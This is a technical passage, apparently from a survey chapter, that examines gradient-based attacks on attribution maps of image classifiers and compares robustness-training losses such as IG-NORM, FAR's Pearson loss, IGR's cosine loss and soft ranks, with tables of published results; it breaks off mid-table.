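A ReLU network's map can have a nonzero derivative with respect to the weights even where its derivative with respect to the input is zero. For example, a network with one hidden unit, $S = v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$, has the map $(vw_1, vw_2)$ whenever the unit is active. Changing $x_1$ slightly has no effect on this map, but changing $w_1$ changes its first score at the rate $v$. Ordinary backpropagation can therefore train the weights to produce a different map, as Schwarzschild and colleagues do. The weight derivative still leaves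 out the jumps in the map when a unit switches on or off.

For searches over inputs, the usual solution is to replace ReLU with a smooth approximation called softplus:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(1+e^{\beta z}\right).$$

The first derivative of softplus is the sigmoid $\sigma(\beta z) = 1/(1+e^{-\beta z})$, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The second derivative is $\beta\,\sigma(\beta z)(1-\sigma(\beta z))$. If we use softplus with $\beta = 10$ in the example above, the map at (1.01, 1) becomes (0.52, 0.48). The first score now falls at a rate of 2.5 as $x_1$ decreases, so gradient descent has a nonzero gradient to follow. After the search, we can check the resulting input on the original ReLU network.

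The parameter $\beta$ involves a trade-off:

| $\beta$ | Largest gap between softplus and ReLU | Second derivative at z = 0 | Second derivative at z = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 2.5 | 0.0005 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 25 | about $10^{-42}$ |

A large $\beta$ keeps the smoothed network close to the original, but then only units very near their switching point contribute to the second derivative. As $\beta$ grows, the second derivative approaches an infinitely narrow spike at zero, which is how Dombrowski and colleagues treat the second derivative of ReLU in their 2020 paper. With a small $\beta$, many units contribute, but the network changes more.

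Integrated Gradients has a less obvious version of the problem, because its computed derivative with respect to the input can be nonzero but wrong. For the earlier function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ with baseline 0, the Integrated Gradients score is 1 for every $x$ above 1, so its true derivative at $x = 2$ is 0. Differentiating the usual sum of gradients gives 1/2 instead, because the calculation includes the increase in distance from the baseline but does not account for the larger share of the path that is flat. With softplus at $\beta = 10$ in place of ReLU and enough points on the path, the result is very close to 0.

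*Explaining Explanations* (2020) makes the same substitution, but to measure how features interact. Earlier methods based on second derivatives couldn't detect any interaction in a ReLU network.

Attacks that search with softplus work on the original networks. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) altered photographs so that their attribution maps would match the map of a different picture. For each of six attribution methods, they used 100 randomly selected images and a few thousand steps of gradient descent. On the original ReLU network, the altered images' maps closely resembled the targets, and the network still assigned every image to its original class.

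The choice of $\beta$ can still distort robustness measurements. The 2019 paper also shows that computing maps with a small $\beta$ makes them harder to manipulate, so a heavily smoothed network can look more robust than the one people use. Ivankay and colleagues avoid changing the maps by keeping ReLU and replacing only its second derivative with that of softplus. But the top-k overlap they measured on a network for handwritten digits still varied considerably with $\beta$. At extreme values, the second derivatives vanished and the attack failed to find good inputs. A high robustness score may therefore mean only that the attacker chose a poor $\beta$.

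### Optimizing one quantity and reporting another

Ghorbani and colleagues faced these problems in their study of fragile maps, which is an early and clear case of optimizing one quantity and reporting another. They reported the overlap of the top 1,000 pixels and Spearman's rho, neither of which has a useful gradient. What one of their attacks reduced was the summed importance of the original top k pixels:

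$$\sum_{i \in S_k} I_i(x).$$

Here $S_k$ is the set of top k pixels in the original map, and $I(x)$ is the current map, whose absolute scores sum to 1. Because $S_k$ is fixed, the sum has an ordinary gradient with respect to the scores. If A is the original map and B the altered one, the sum for k = 3 falls from 0.90 to 0.82.

Besides this top-k attack, they designed one that moves the map's centre of mass (the average pixel position, weighted by importance) as far as possible. A third concentrates importance in a chosen region. In one example, it moved the highlights from a truck to a cloud above it.

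They ran the first two attacks on the 512 photographs from their random-noise test, using SqueezeNet, a small image network. They tested plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. Each attack took 300 steps, and each step moved every pixel value by 0.5 in the direction of the gradient's sign and undid any change beyond a fixed limit, such as 8. They kept the image with the largest change in the optimized quantity, provided that the network still gave it the original label. They used softplus to compute the gradients and found that the images also worked against the original ReLU network.

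The top-k and centre-of-mass attacks had similar effects, and both reduced overlap and rank correlation far more than random noise did. Integrated Gradients was the hardest method to attack. On the smaller CIFAR-10 images, where k was 100, both attacks again had more effect than noise, but the maps were less fragile than on ImageNet.

The summed importance and the reported measures can come apart. The table shows three possible replacements for A, with k = 3.

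| Map after the change | Summed importance of the original top three | Top-3 overlap | Spearman's rho |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| (0.20, 0.18, 0.17, 0.16, 0.15, 0.14) | 0.55 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.53, 0.36, 0.02, 0.05, 0.03, 0.01) | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

An attacker who minimizes the sum would prefer the map in the middle row, even though its features are in the same order as in A. In the bottom row, the sum rises slightly from 0.90 but the overlap falls.

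The conclusion that the maps are fragile holds despite this mismatch. Ghorbani and colleagues measured the overlap directly, so the drops they report are real, and an attack better suited to overlap could only have made them larger. The mismatch matters more when someone uses the same attack to show that a model is robust. Ivankay and colleagues test their trained models with the summed top-k attack, using 7 steps and 3 restarts, and report overlap and Kendall's tau. A high overlap shows that the model resists this attack, but a different one might still reduce the overlap.

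Ghorbani and colleagues also found that the displacement of a map's centre of mass matched visible change better than overlap or rank correlation did. The centre-of-mass attack changed the maps' appearance the most, even though the top-k attack did about as well on those two measures. Random noise, by contrast, replaced most of the top 1,000 pixels but barely changed the map's overall shape. The finding about visible change seems to rest on the researchers' own comparison of the maps, as they describe no survey of viewers.

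The centre of mass also has a weakness, because two maps can have the same centre without sharing any important features. Suppose six features lie in a row. If one map puts half its importance on each of the two middle features and another puts half on each end feature, both maps have their centre at position 3.5.

### The cost of doing without gradients

One can avoid all three requirements by changing the input or the weights at random, computing the actual score each time, and moving towards the changes that helped. This works with LIME maps and top-k overlap if the random changes are large enough to alter the ranking, but it requires many evaluations.

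Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022), in *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, allowed 50,000 queries per image to make its attribution map match a target. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SAFARI*, considered smoothing ReLU too strong an assumption and used a genetic algorithm instead. With 1,000 candidate inputs over 500 rounds, the algorithm needs about 500,000 attribution maps per input. For LIME or SHAP, each map takes many model evaluations. In the example shown in *SAFARI*, using more than 500 candidates brought no significant improvement.

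Theory suggests that the extra computation needed without gradients grows with the number of adjustable values, $d$. *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (2013) finds that a method using two function values per step needs on the order of $d$ times as many steps as one with gradients. *Zeroth-order parallel sampling* (2026) gives the same factor for another class of well-behaved problems. For a 224 by 224 colour image, $d$ is 150,528, and for a network's weights it can be in the billions. According to *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (2026), it is not fully settled how much of this extra computation is unavoidable when the function values are exact.

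Recent results with language models are much better than the theory suggests. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) fine-tuned models with billions of parameters using very few random variants per step, and *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) mentions 30 as a population size that has worked, where researchers had long assumed thousands were necessary. Those experiments started from trained models and didn't involve attribution maps. *Position* (2026), which argues that gradient-free training is underexplored, says progress remains limited in applications that require training from scratch.

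Another option is to add the random noise only to the scores in the map, as *Learning with Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers* (2020) proposes for ranking and similar operations. Ranking a few noisy copies of a map takes far less computation than running the network again, and backpropagation can compute the rest of the gradient. For example, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.02 on each of B's scores, feature 3 outranks feature 4 in 36% of the copies. As feature 3's score rises from 0.02 to 0.03, this share increases smoothly to 50%, so the average rank has a nonzero gradient, unlike the exact rank.

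## Pearson correlation and cosine similarity as training losses

To make a network's attribution maps more stable, researchers usually train it on a differentiable surrogate for rank correlation or top-k overlap. They have tried the distance between two maps, Pearson correlation and cosine similarity. All three have useful gradients, but they also depend on the sizes of the scores, so improving them doesn't guarantee that the feature rankings will match more closely.

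### Distance between maps

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, penalized networks whose attributions could shift a lot when someone altered the image slightly. Their penalty uses Integrated Gradients in an unusual way. It explains the classification loss $\ell$ instead of a class score, and its baseline is the original image $x$ instead of a black one. Write $\mathrm{IG}(x \to \tilde x)$ for the resulting map, where $\tilde x$ is the altered image. The objective, called IG-NORM, is

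$$\ell(x) + \lambda \max_{\tilde x} \sum_i \left|\mathrm{IG}_i(x \to \tilde x)\right|.$$

The maximum is over all images that differ from $x$ by at most a small limit $\epsilon$ at any pixel, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

The absolute values are essential because they stop positive and negative scores from canceling. Without them, two pixels with contributions of 3 and -3 would go unpenalized. By completeness, the signed scores add up to $\ell(\tilde x) - \ell(x)$, so with $\lambda = 1$ and no absolute values, the objective would reduce to the largest possible $\ell(\tilde x)$. That is ordinary adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to make it fail. A second version, IG-SUM-NORM, adds the penalty to adversarial training.

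Ivankay and colleagues show that the IG-NORM penalty is an L1 distance, meaning the sum of the absolute differences between two maps. (The original image's own map is zero everywhere here, because the image is its own baseline.) Distance is a poor guide to ranking. Each map in this table is at an L1 distance of 0.60 from A = (0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02):

| Altered map | Pearson correlation | Cosine similarity | Kendall's tau |
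| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.07 |
| A with every score multiplied by 1.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.80, 0.10, 0.05, 0.03, 0.015, 0.005) | 0.90 | 0.91 | 1 |

A network can also lower the distance by shrinking all its scores. Dividing A and B by 10 cuts the distance between them to 0.06 but leaves tau at 0.07. Wang and Kong show the same problem on a real image, where three altered maps are all at an L1 distance of 0.7 from the original but have very different tau values.

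The choice of baseline causes a further mismatch, because people usually look at maps computed from a black baseline image. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ from the first section, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) returns (0, 1) at the input (1.01, 1) and (0.99, 0) at the input (0.99, 1), so nearly all the credit moves to the other feature. But with (1.01, 1) as the baseline, the map at (0.99, 1) is (-0.01, 0), whose absolute scores sum to 0.01. Changing each feature by up to 0.02 from that baseline cannot raise the sum above 0.02. The penalty can therefore be tiny even where small input changes greatly alter the usual maps.

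The method still helped in practice. Chen and colleagues tested it on four datasets, including MNIST (handwritten digits) and a set of flower photographs. They attacked each test image with Ghorbani and colleagues' top-k attack, which searches for a small change to the image that lowers the importance of the k pixels originally ranked highest. They compared the Integrated Gradients maps before and after the attack, with k = 100 for the digits and k = 1,000 for the flowers.

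| Training | MNIST: overlap | MNIST: tau | Flowers: overlap | Flowers: tau |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Adversarial | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| IG-NORM | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| IG-SUM-NORM | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

Adversarial training, which doesn't compare maps, accounts for most of the improvement on the flowers. Chen and colleagues' claim that their models are consistently better than adversarially trained ones on attributional robustness holds for overlap but not for tau. IG-NORM had a slightly lower tau than adversarial training on the flowers and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. The flower results come from only 136 test images.

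They also report that training didn't minimize the penalty very well. On MNIST, the classification loss typically ended at about 1, while the penalty was still between 10 and 20. They suspect the cause was the second derivatives, which made training less stable as networks got deeper. A better optimizer may therefore achieve larger improvements with the same objective than the table shows.

### Pearson correlation in FAR

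FAR, the framework of Ivankay and colleagues, lets the researcher choose both the attribution method and the measure of dissimilarity, provided that both are smooth. Their own choice was Integrated Gradients with a black baseline and a loss derived from Pearson correlation:

$$L_r = 1 - \frac{r+1}{2} = \frac{1-r}{2}.$$

This loss is 0 for maps with r = 1, 1 for maps with r = -1, and 0.125 for A and B. It is a quarter of the squared distance between the two maps after each is centred and scaled to unit length, because that squared distance is $2(1-r)$. FAR therefore also trains on a distance, but a network can't reduce this one by shrinking its scores.

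The researchers built two objectives from this loss. The first, AAT (adversarial attributional training), is

$$\ell(x) + \lambda \max_{\tilde x} L_r\big(\mathrm{IG}(\tilde x), \mathrm{IG}(x)\big).$$

Here the network learns to classify the original image and to keep its map stable. The second, AdvAAT, moves the classification loss inside the maximum:

$$\max_{\tilde x} \Big\{ \ell(\tilde x) + \lambda L_r\big(\mathrm{IG}(\tilde x), \mathrm{IG}(x)\big) \Big\}.$$

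The search is now for an image that both confuses the classifier and changes the map, and the network is trained to do well on that image.

Each training step of AAT has an inner search and an outer update:

1. Compute the map of the original image and start the search near that image.
2. Compute the map of the current altered image and the gradient of $L_r$ with respect to its pixels.
3. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises $L_r$, then undo any change beyond $\epsilon$.
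4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to seven times, stopping early if the predicted class changes.
5. Hold the altered image fixed and update the network's weights to reduce the whole objective.

For the gradient in step 2, the search uses softplus in place of ReLU's second derivative.

As printed, the algorithm starts the search for AAT at the original image, where the two maps are identical and r = 1. The gradient of r is zero at this maximum, so in exact arithmetic the search can't move. A random starting point would fix this, and the paper's settings list three restarts, which would be pointless if they all began at the same place. AdvAAT doesn't have this problem, because the classification loss has a nonzero gradient at the original image.

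The objective also assumes that the map should stay the same whenever a small change to the image leaves the predicted label the same. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) argues against judging the similarity of inputs only by their appearance or pixel values, and proposes a measure that takes the network's outputs into account. If a small change lowers the probability of the predicted class from 0.99 to 0.55, a faithful map might well have to change.

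Ivankay and colleagues rely on the results below, rather than a proof, to argue that Pearson correlation is a good proxy for Kendall's tau and top-k overlap. No general proof is possible, since tau and Pearson's r can have opposite signs.

### Results of training on Pearson correlation

Ivankay and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary networks with their objectives, then attacked the fine-tuned networks with the summed top-k attack and measured the damage using Integrated Gradients maps. The table gives averages over three runs for three of their five datasets. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with fewer classes. Align is a competing method by Singh and colleagues that trains the gradient map to resemble the image itself. "Accuracy under attack" is measured under a separate attack that tries to change the predicted label.

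| Dataset and training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Top-k overlap | Kendall's tau |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.4% | 12.1% | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 98.9% | 92.7% | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| MNIST, Align | 98.7% | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| MNIST, AAT | 98.4% | 0.0% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| MNIST, AdvAAT | 98.7% | 77.1% | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 89.9% | 0.0% | 0.17 | -0.02 |
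| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.3% | 43.9% | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10, Align | 89.8% | 37.6% | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10, AAT | 73.7% | 0.4% | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-10, AdvAAT | 72.2% | 24.9% | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Restricted ImageNet, ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Restricted ImageNet, adversarial | 80.0% | 68.2% | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Restricted ImageNet, Align | 82.3% | 67.7% | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Restricted ImageNet, AAT | 88.4% | 0.02% | 0.91 | 0.78 |
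| Restricted ImageNet, AdvAAT | 80.2% | 61.1% | 0.90 | 0.79 |

On MNIST, AAT raised top-k overlap from 0.43 to 0.76 and tau from 0.10 to 0.72, while accuracy fell by one percentage point. Chance doesn't explain the overlap. With k = 50, even if only the digit's roughly 150 pixels could rank in the top 50, the overlap expected by chance would be 0.33, and the overlap corrected for chance would still rise from 0.15 to 0.64.

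The tau on MNIST is harder to interpret because every black pixel scores exactly zero, which gives the original map many ties. If 150 of the 784 pixels aren't black and the altered image's map has no ties, tau-b can't exceed 0.59. The average of 0.72 suggests that the attack left much of the background at zero, or that the code handled ties differently.

On photographs, Pearson correlation looks like a better proxy for overlap than for tau. Compared with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, AAT raised overlap by 0.20 but tau by only 0.04. On Restricted ImageNet, it raised overlap by 0.10 and did not raise tau. We would expect this because the gradient of r is usually largest for the features with the largest scores, so training on r does little to keep the low-scoring features in order.

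AAT also reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 89.9% to 73.7%. One possible reason is that the objective favours networks that behave almost linearly. A linear model's gradient map doesn't change with the input, and its Integrated Gradients map changes only in proportion to the input, but a linear model classifies photographs poorly. Accuracy fell far less on Restricted ImageNet, where the limit on pixel changes was a third as large.

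AAT also leaves the network's predictions easy to change. On all three datasets, an attacker could make the network misclassify almost every test image. The attribution results count only altered images that keep their label, so the stability they show applies only while the prediction is unchanged. AdvAAT corrects much of this weakness, but its accuracy under attack is still lower than that of plain adversarial training.

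Align did better than both FAR objectives on photographs. The Align figures for CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs come from the Align paper, so differences in the attack may explain part of the gap. Ivankay and colleagues ran Align themselves on Restricted ImageNet, where its overlap was about the same as AAT's and its tau was higher, at 0.86 against 0.78. AAT was more accurate there, at 88.4% against 82.3%.

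Align did badly on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which Ivankay's team blames on the images' black pixels. Align multiplies the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's value, so a black pixel contributes zero whatever its gradient is, and the training has no effect on that gradient. Rescaling the images to run from -1 to 1 hardly helped. Pearson correlation avoids the problem because it compares two attribution maps rather than a map and an image.

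The stability that AAT produces is partly specific to the attribution method used in training. Ivankay and colleagues also attacked the plain gradient maps of their MNIST networks. With PyTorch's default starting weights, AAT raised overlap from 0.23 to 0.39 and tau from 0.20 to 0.28, much smaller gains than for Integrated Gradients.

In the same experiment, the method of choosing a network's random starting weights strongly affected the overlap. Across ordinary networks trained with seven such methods, the overlap ranged from 0.09 to 0.27, while accuracy ranged only from 98.8% to 99.2%. For two of the seven, adversarial training gave a higher tau than AAT. A small difference between two training methods therefore means little unless it recurs over several choices of starting weights.

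### Cosine similarity and the expected tau

Wang and Kong wanted a surrogate with a theoretical link to Kendall's tau. They objected that FAR offers no such link for Pearson correlation, which they also consider unstable on nearly flat maps. They prove, roughly, that if an altered map $X$ has a higher cosine similarity with the original map $Y$ than another altered map $X'$ does, then its tau with $Y$ is, on average, at least as high as that of $X'$.

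The result requires that no score in any of the maps is negative. It also requires a chain of steps from $X$ to $X'$, in which each step either swaps two scores or multiplies one score by a number between 0 and 1, and no step raises the cosine similarity with $Y$. The average is over random maps $Y$ that meet this condition.

The proof treats the two kinds of step separately. Suppose a step swaps the scores $x_p$ and $x_q$. The length of the map stays the same, so the cosine falls exactly when

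$$(x_p - x_q)(y_p - y_q) > 0,$$

which means that the two features were in the same order in both maps before the swap. Afterwards they are in opposite orders, which lowers tau. The swap can also affect pairs that include a third feature with a score between $x_p$ and $x_q$. If that feature also lies between the two in $Y$, tau falls further, and otherwise the effects cancel. A swap that lowers the cosine therefore lowers tau for every map $Y$, and no averaging is necessary.

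This half of the proof applies equally to Pearson correlation. A swap doesn't change the map's mean either, so r falls exactly when the cosine does.

The average is necessary for the other kind of step. Suppose the largest score, $x_1$, shrinks until it is just below the second largest, $x_2$. Only this pair changes order, so tau falls if $y_1 > y_2$ and rises if $y_1 < y_2$. The fall in cosine makes $y_1 > y_2$ at least as likely as $y_1 < y_2$, but doesn't guarantee it.

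That step also relies on the theorem's implicit assumption that $y_1$ and $y_2$ are equally likely to be the larger score before we know anything about the cosine. This holds if all the scores in $Y$ are independent draws from one distribution. It doesn't hold for most photographs, where pixels near the centre tend to matter more than those in the corners.

It is also unclear how often a suitable chain exists. Wang and Kong searched for chains between maps with up to ten features and found one in at least 80% of cases. They argue that larger maps have many more possible chains, but checking every pair would take too much computation.

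The theorem doesn't hold pair by pair. To help show this, the next table compares a reference map, (0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 1.00), with two others. The reference and one of the others are the maps that Jukić and colleagues used for the Rashomon sentence, and the third map is new.

| Map | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation | Kendall's tau |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.06, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01, 0.80) | 0.995 | 0.99 | -0.43 |
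| (0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95, 1.00) | 0.52 | 0.65 | 1 |

The first map has a much higher cosine than the second, but it reverses the order of six of the seven features, while the second orders all seven correctly. A map can reverse these six features and still have a cosine arbitrarily close to 1. For example, if we divide the six small scores in both the reference and the first map by 10, the cosine rises to 0.99995 and tau stays at -0.43.

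The theorem is about an average, so this doesn't contradict it. But a training loss works on one image at a time, and real attribution maps often resemble the reference here, with a few large scores and a long tail.

### The IGR loss

The loss that Wang and Kong built on the theorem is called the integrated gradients regularizer, or IGR:

$$\ell(\tilde x) + \lambda\Big(1 - \cos\big(\mathrm{IG}(x), \mathrm{IG}(\tilde x)\big)\Big).$$

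It resembles AdvAAT, but to save time it reuses the images that adversarial training has already altered to change the prediction, instead of searching for the image whose map differs most.

Training includes a classification loss because cosine similarity ignores the length of a map. By completeness, Integrated Gradients scores add up to the class score if the baseline's score is zero, so a non-negative map can't be longer than that score. Wang and Kong therefore associate a longer map with a more secure prediction. In their view, the cosine term keeps the map's direction fixed during training, while the adversarial term keeps the map long.

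They also found a connection with the switching of ReLU units. For a network with one hidden layer, random weights and a nearly uniform image, they derive

$$\cos\big(\mathrm{IG}(x), \mathrm{IG}(\tilde x)\big) \approx \frac{P(\text{active on both})}{\sqrt{P(\text{active on } x)\,P(\text{active on } \tilde x)}},$$

where each $P$ is the share of hidden units that are active. If half the units are active on each image and 40% are active on both, the cosine is about 0.8. This makes sense because a ReLU network has the same gradient at two inputs that activate the same units. In their experiments, IGR raised this ratio on every dataset, though sometimes only slightly, as from 0.40 to 0.43 for one network on MNIST.

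Pearson correlation and cosine similarity have similar gradients for A and B. Both gradients raise B's first score and lower its second, and these two features account for 63% of the total absolute gradient for Pearson and 67% for cosine. They differ in sign only on feature 4, whose score is 0.05 in A and 0.03 in B. The cosine gradient raises B's score on this feature, while the Pearson gradient slightly lowers it because Pearson correlation depends only on scores relative to the average.

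### Results with cosine similarity

Wang and Kong added IGR to three forms of adversarial training. AT is the standard form, TRADES also penalizes differences between the predictions for the original and altered images, and MART gives more weight to images the network misclassifies. They ran the top-k attack for 200 steps, five times per image, with k = 100 on the two MNIST datasets and k = 1,000 on CIFAR-10. Each cell shows the top-k overlap followed by Kendall's tau.

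| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.32, 0.10 | 0.43, 0.19 | 0.47, 0.17 |
| IG-SUM-NORM | 0.42, 0.22 | 0.57, 0.41 | 0.79, 0.69 |
| AdvAAT | 0.52, 0.38 | 0.74, 0.58 | 0.72, 0.55 |
| AT | 0.34, 0.18 | 0.32, 0.15 | 0.72, 0.56 |
| AT + IGR | 0.33, 0.16 | 0.53, 0.38 | 0.73, 0.58 |
| TRADES | 0.36, 0.21 | 0.57, 0.26 | 0.78, 0.69 |
| TRADES + AdvAAT | 0.52, 0.43 | 0.79, 0.58 | 0.71, 0.52 |
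| TRADES + IGR | 0.56, 0.45 | 0.81, 0.66 | 0.80, 0.69 |
| MART | 0.33, 0.13 | 0.59, 0.43 | 0.76, 0.62 |
| MART + IGR | 0.37, 0.19 | 0.58, 0.43 | 0.77, 0.63 |

TRADES with IGR has the best result in every column, but adding IGR did not always improve the scores. On MNIST, it lowered AT's overlap from 34.4% to 33.4% and its tau from 0.185 to 0.158. On Fashion-MNIST, it lowered MART's overlap from 58.6% to 58.0%. The paper nevertheless says that models trained with IGR beat their counterparts on both measures, and it later describes these two cases as less significant improvements.

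IGR usually had little effect on ordinary accuracy and often raised it slightly. The exception was AT on Fashion-MNIST, where accuracy fell from 89.8% to 81.0% while overlap rose from 0.32 to 0.53.

With this k, chance alone gives an overlap of 0.33 on CIFAR-10 and 0.13 on MNIST, so the raw overlaps on the two datasets are not directly comparable. The ordinary network's raw overlap is 0.47 on CIFAR-10 and 0.32 on MNIST, but after correcting for chance it scores 0.21 and 0.22, so its maps are about equally fragile on both. For TRADES on CIFAR-10, the corrected score is 0.68 without IGR, 0.71 with it, and 0.57 with AdvAAT.

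Adding IGR to TRADES on CIFAR-10 raised tau only from 0.690 to 0.694, a change small enough that it could come from the random starting weights. The distance-based IG-SUM-NORM also reached a tau of 0.690 on CIFAR-10. If distance were as unsuitable as the argument from equal distances implies, we would expect a larger gap.

The most direct comparison of the two measures is between TRADES with AdvAAT, which uses Pearson correlation, and IGR, which uses cosine similarity. IGR did better in all six comparisons, and on CIFAR-10 TRADES with AdvAAT did worse than even TRADES alone. Wang and Kong take this as support for cosine similarity, but there are at least two reasons to doubt this.

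FAR's loss is $(1-r)/2$ and IGR's is $1-\cos$, so with the same $\lambda$, the Pearson term has half the weight. Comparing the two losses at their best settings would require a search over $\lambda$ for each.

Second, the IGR formula uses signed Integrated Gradients, although the theorem assumes non-negative scores. On signed maps, r and the cosine are often almost equal. For example, if the average score is a tenth of the root-mean-square score in both maps, a cosine of 0.700 corresponds to r = 0.697. Subtracting the average could then hardly explain a difference in tau of 0.17. The measures would differ more if the code takes absolute values first. If it doesn't, the weight of the penalty or the choice of altered images seems a more likely cause of the difference in tau.

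AdvAAT also did much worse here than in the tests by its own designers. On MNIST, for example, its overlap fell from 0.77 to 0.52 and its tau from 0.73 to 0.38. The set-ups differ in several ways:

| Setting | Ivankay and colleagues | Wang and Kong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack steps | 7 | 200 |
| k on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | 50 | 100 |
| k on CIFAR-10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Largest pixel change, MNIST | 0.3 | 0.3 |
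| Largest pixel change, Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Largest pixel change, CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The number of steps is probably the most important difference. In FAR's evaluation, each step moved a pixel by about 17% of the allowed change, so seven steps were barely enough to reach the limit if they all went in the same direction. An attack with 200 steps can change direction many times. FAR's network was also trained against the same seven-step attack used to evaluate it. The larger k has the opposite effect on CIFAR-10, because it raises the overlap expected by chance from 3% to 33%. After correction, AdvAAT's overlap on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.90 to 0.59.

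Attack strength can't be the whole explanation, though. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a tau of -0.02 under FAR's seven-step attack and 0.17 under Wang and Kong's 200-step attack, so the supposedly weaker attack did more damage. The two teams used different networks, and probably other settings that matter. Results for the same method in two papers aren't comparable. This includes figures that Ivankay and colleagues copied from earlier work, such as the IG-SUM-NORM results on MNIST, which Chen and colleagues had measured with 100 attack steps.

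### Stable maps from a high learning rate

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) made maps more stable by raising the learning rate, the size of each step in gradient descent, to just below the point at which training breaks down. They did not compare any maps during training.

The explanation involves curvature, which is how quickly a gradient changes from point to point. If the loss curves sharply with respect to the weights, large steps overshoot and the network can't settle there. Training with a high learning rate can therefore end only where the loss is fairly flat. For a squared-error loss, earlier work bounds a measure of the total curvature by 2 divided by the learning rate. Raising the rate from 0.005 to 0.5, as the team did for ResNet-50, lowers this bound from 400 to 4.

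That concerns the weights, whereas the stability of a gradient map depends on curvature with respect to the input. Mehrpanah and colleagues connect the two with a known inequality that bounds the input gradients in terms of the weight gradients. Their result is about averages and assumes training is close to convergence. It also assumes that a ratio of signal to sensitivity inside the network doesn't fall as the learning rate rises. They checked this last assumption on a small network trained on MNIST.

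They measured sensitivity as the distance between the maps before and after an attack, each scaled to unit length, with a small correction for changes in the output. The distance itself is $\sqrt{2(1-\cos)}$, so it carries the same information as cosine similarity and is 0 when the maps point in the same direction. The main experiments used plain gradient maps and Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet.

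| Training of ResNet-50 | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning rate of 0.005 | 77% | 0.61 |
| Learning rate of 0.5 | 83% | 0.10 |
| Explicit curvature penalty | 84% | 0.11 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 |
| Softplus in place of ReLU, during training | 75% | 0.10 |
| Softplus in place of ReLU, after training | 10% | 0.00 |

The high learning rate matched the explicit curvature penalty in about a quarter of the training time and also improved accuracy. In the last row, replacing ReLU after training gave almost perfectly stable maps but reduced the network to guessing among ten classes, so sensitivity alone is not enough to judge a method.

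The gains were smaller for a vision transformer on the same images, where sensitivity fell from 0.11 to 0.07. The team had to use a learning rate ten times lower for the transformer's final classification layer, because a uniformly high rate made training unstable. Maps made from the transformer's attention weights didn't benefit in general, and the sensitivity of the average attention map rose from 0.03 to 0.11.

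The results for Integrated Gradients, which FAR and IGR use, depend on the dataset. On Imagenette, the high learning rate reduced the sensitivity of ResNet-50 from 0.10 to 0.05. On CIFAR-10, the sensitivity of a smaller network did not improve, going from 0.11 to 0.14.

The attack may also have been too weak to find the worst cases. It ran for ten steps and relied on second derivatives, which are nonzero for a ReLU network here because the maps explain log-probabilities instead of class scores. Those derivatives come only from converting scores into probabilities, so they leave out the jumps in the gradient that occur when ReLU units switch on or off.

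Mehrpanah and colleagues don't compare their method with FAR or IGR, and their main results include neither tau nor top-k overlap. For a single image, a sensitivity of 0.10 corresponds to a cosine of 0.995. The seven-feature example above had the same cosine but a tau of -0.43, so even in the most stable of these maps, the order of the low-attribution features could change a lot.

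## Soft ranks and margins that approximate the order of features

A training loss based on soft ranks can follow the order of the features more closely than one based on Pearson correlation or cosine similarity. Soft ranks are fractional ranks, such as 5.7 in place of 6, that change smoothly with the scores, so gradient descent can use them. Another option, without using ranks, is to train the network to keep a wide gap between the scores of its top k features and the rest.

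### Pairwise soft ranks

The simplest soft rank uses the earlier formula for a feature's rank, with a sigmoid in place of each yes-or-no comparison:

$$\mathrm{softrank}_i = 1 + \sum_{j \neq i} \sigma\!\left(\frac{b_j - b_i}{T}\right).$$

A feature that scores far above feature $i$ adds almost 1 to the sum, one that scores far below adds almost 0, and one with the same score adds 1/2. The temperature $T$ determines how large a difference counts as far.

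The table shows how $T$ affects B's third feature, which has a score of 0.02 and an exact rank of 6. The slope is the change in soft rank per unit of score. The last column, soft Spearman, is the Pearson correlation between the soft ranks of A and B. The exact Spearman's rho is 0.37.

| T | Soft rank of feature 3 | Slope | Soft Spearman of A and B |
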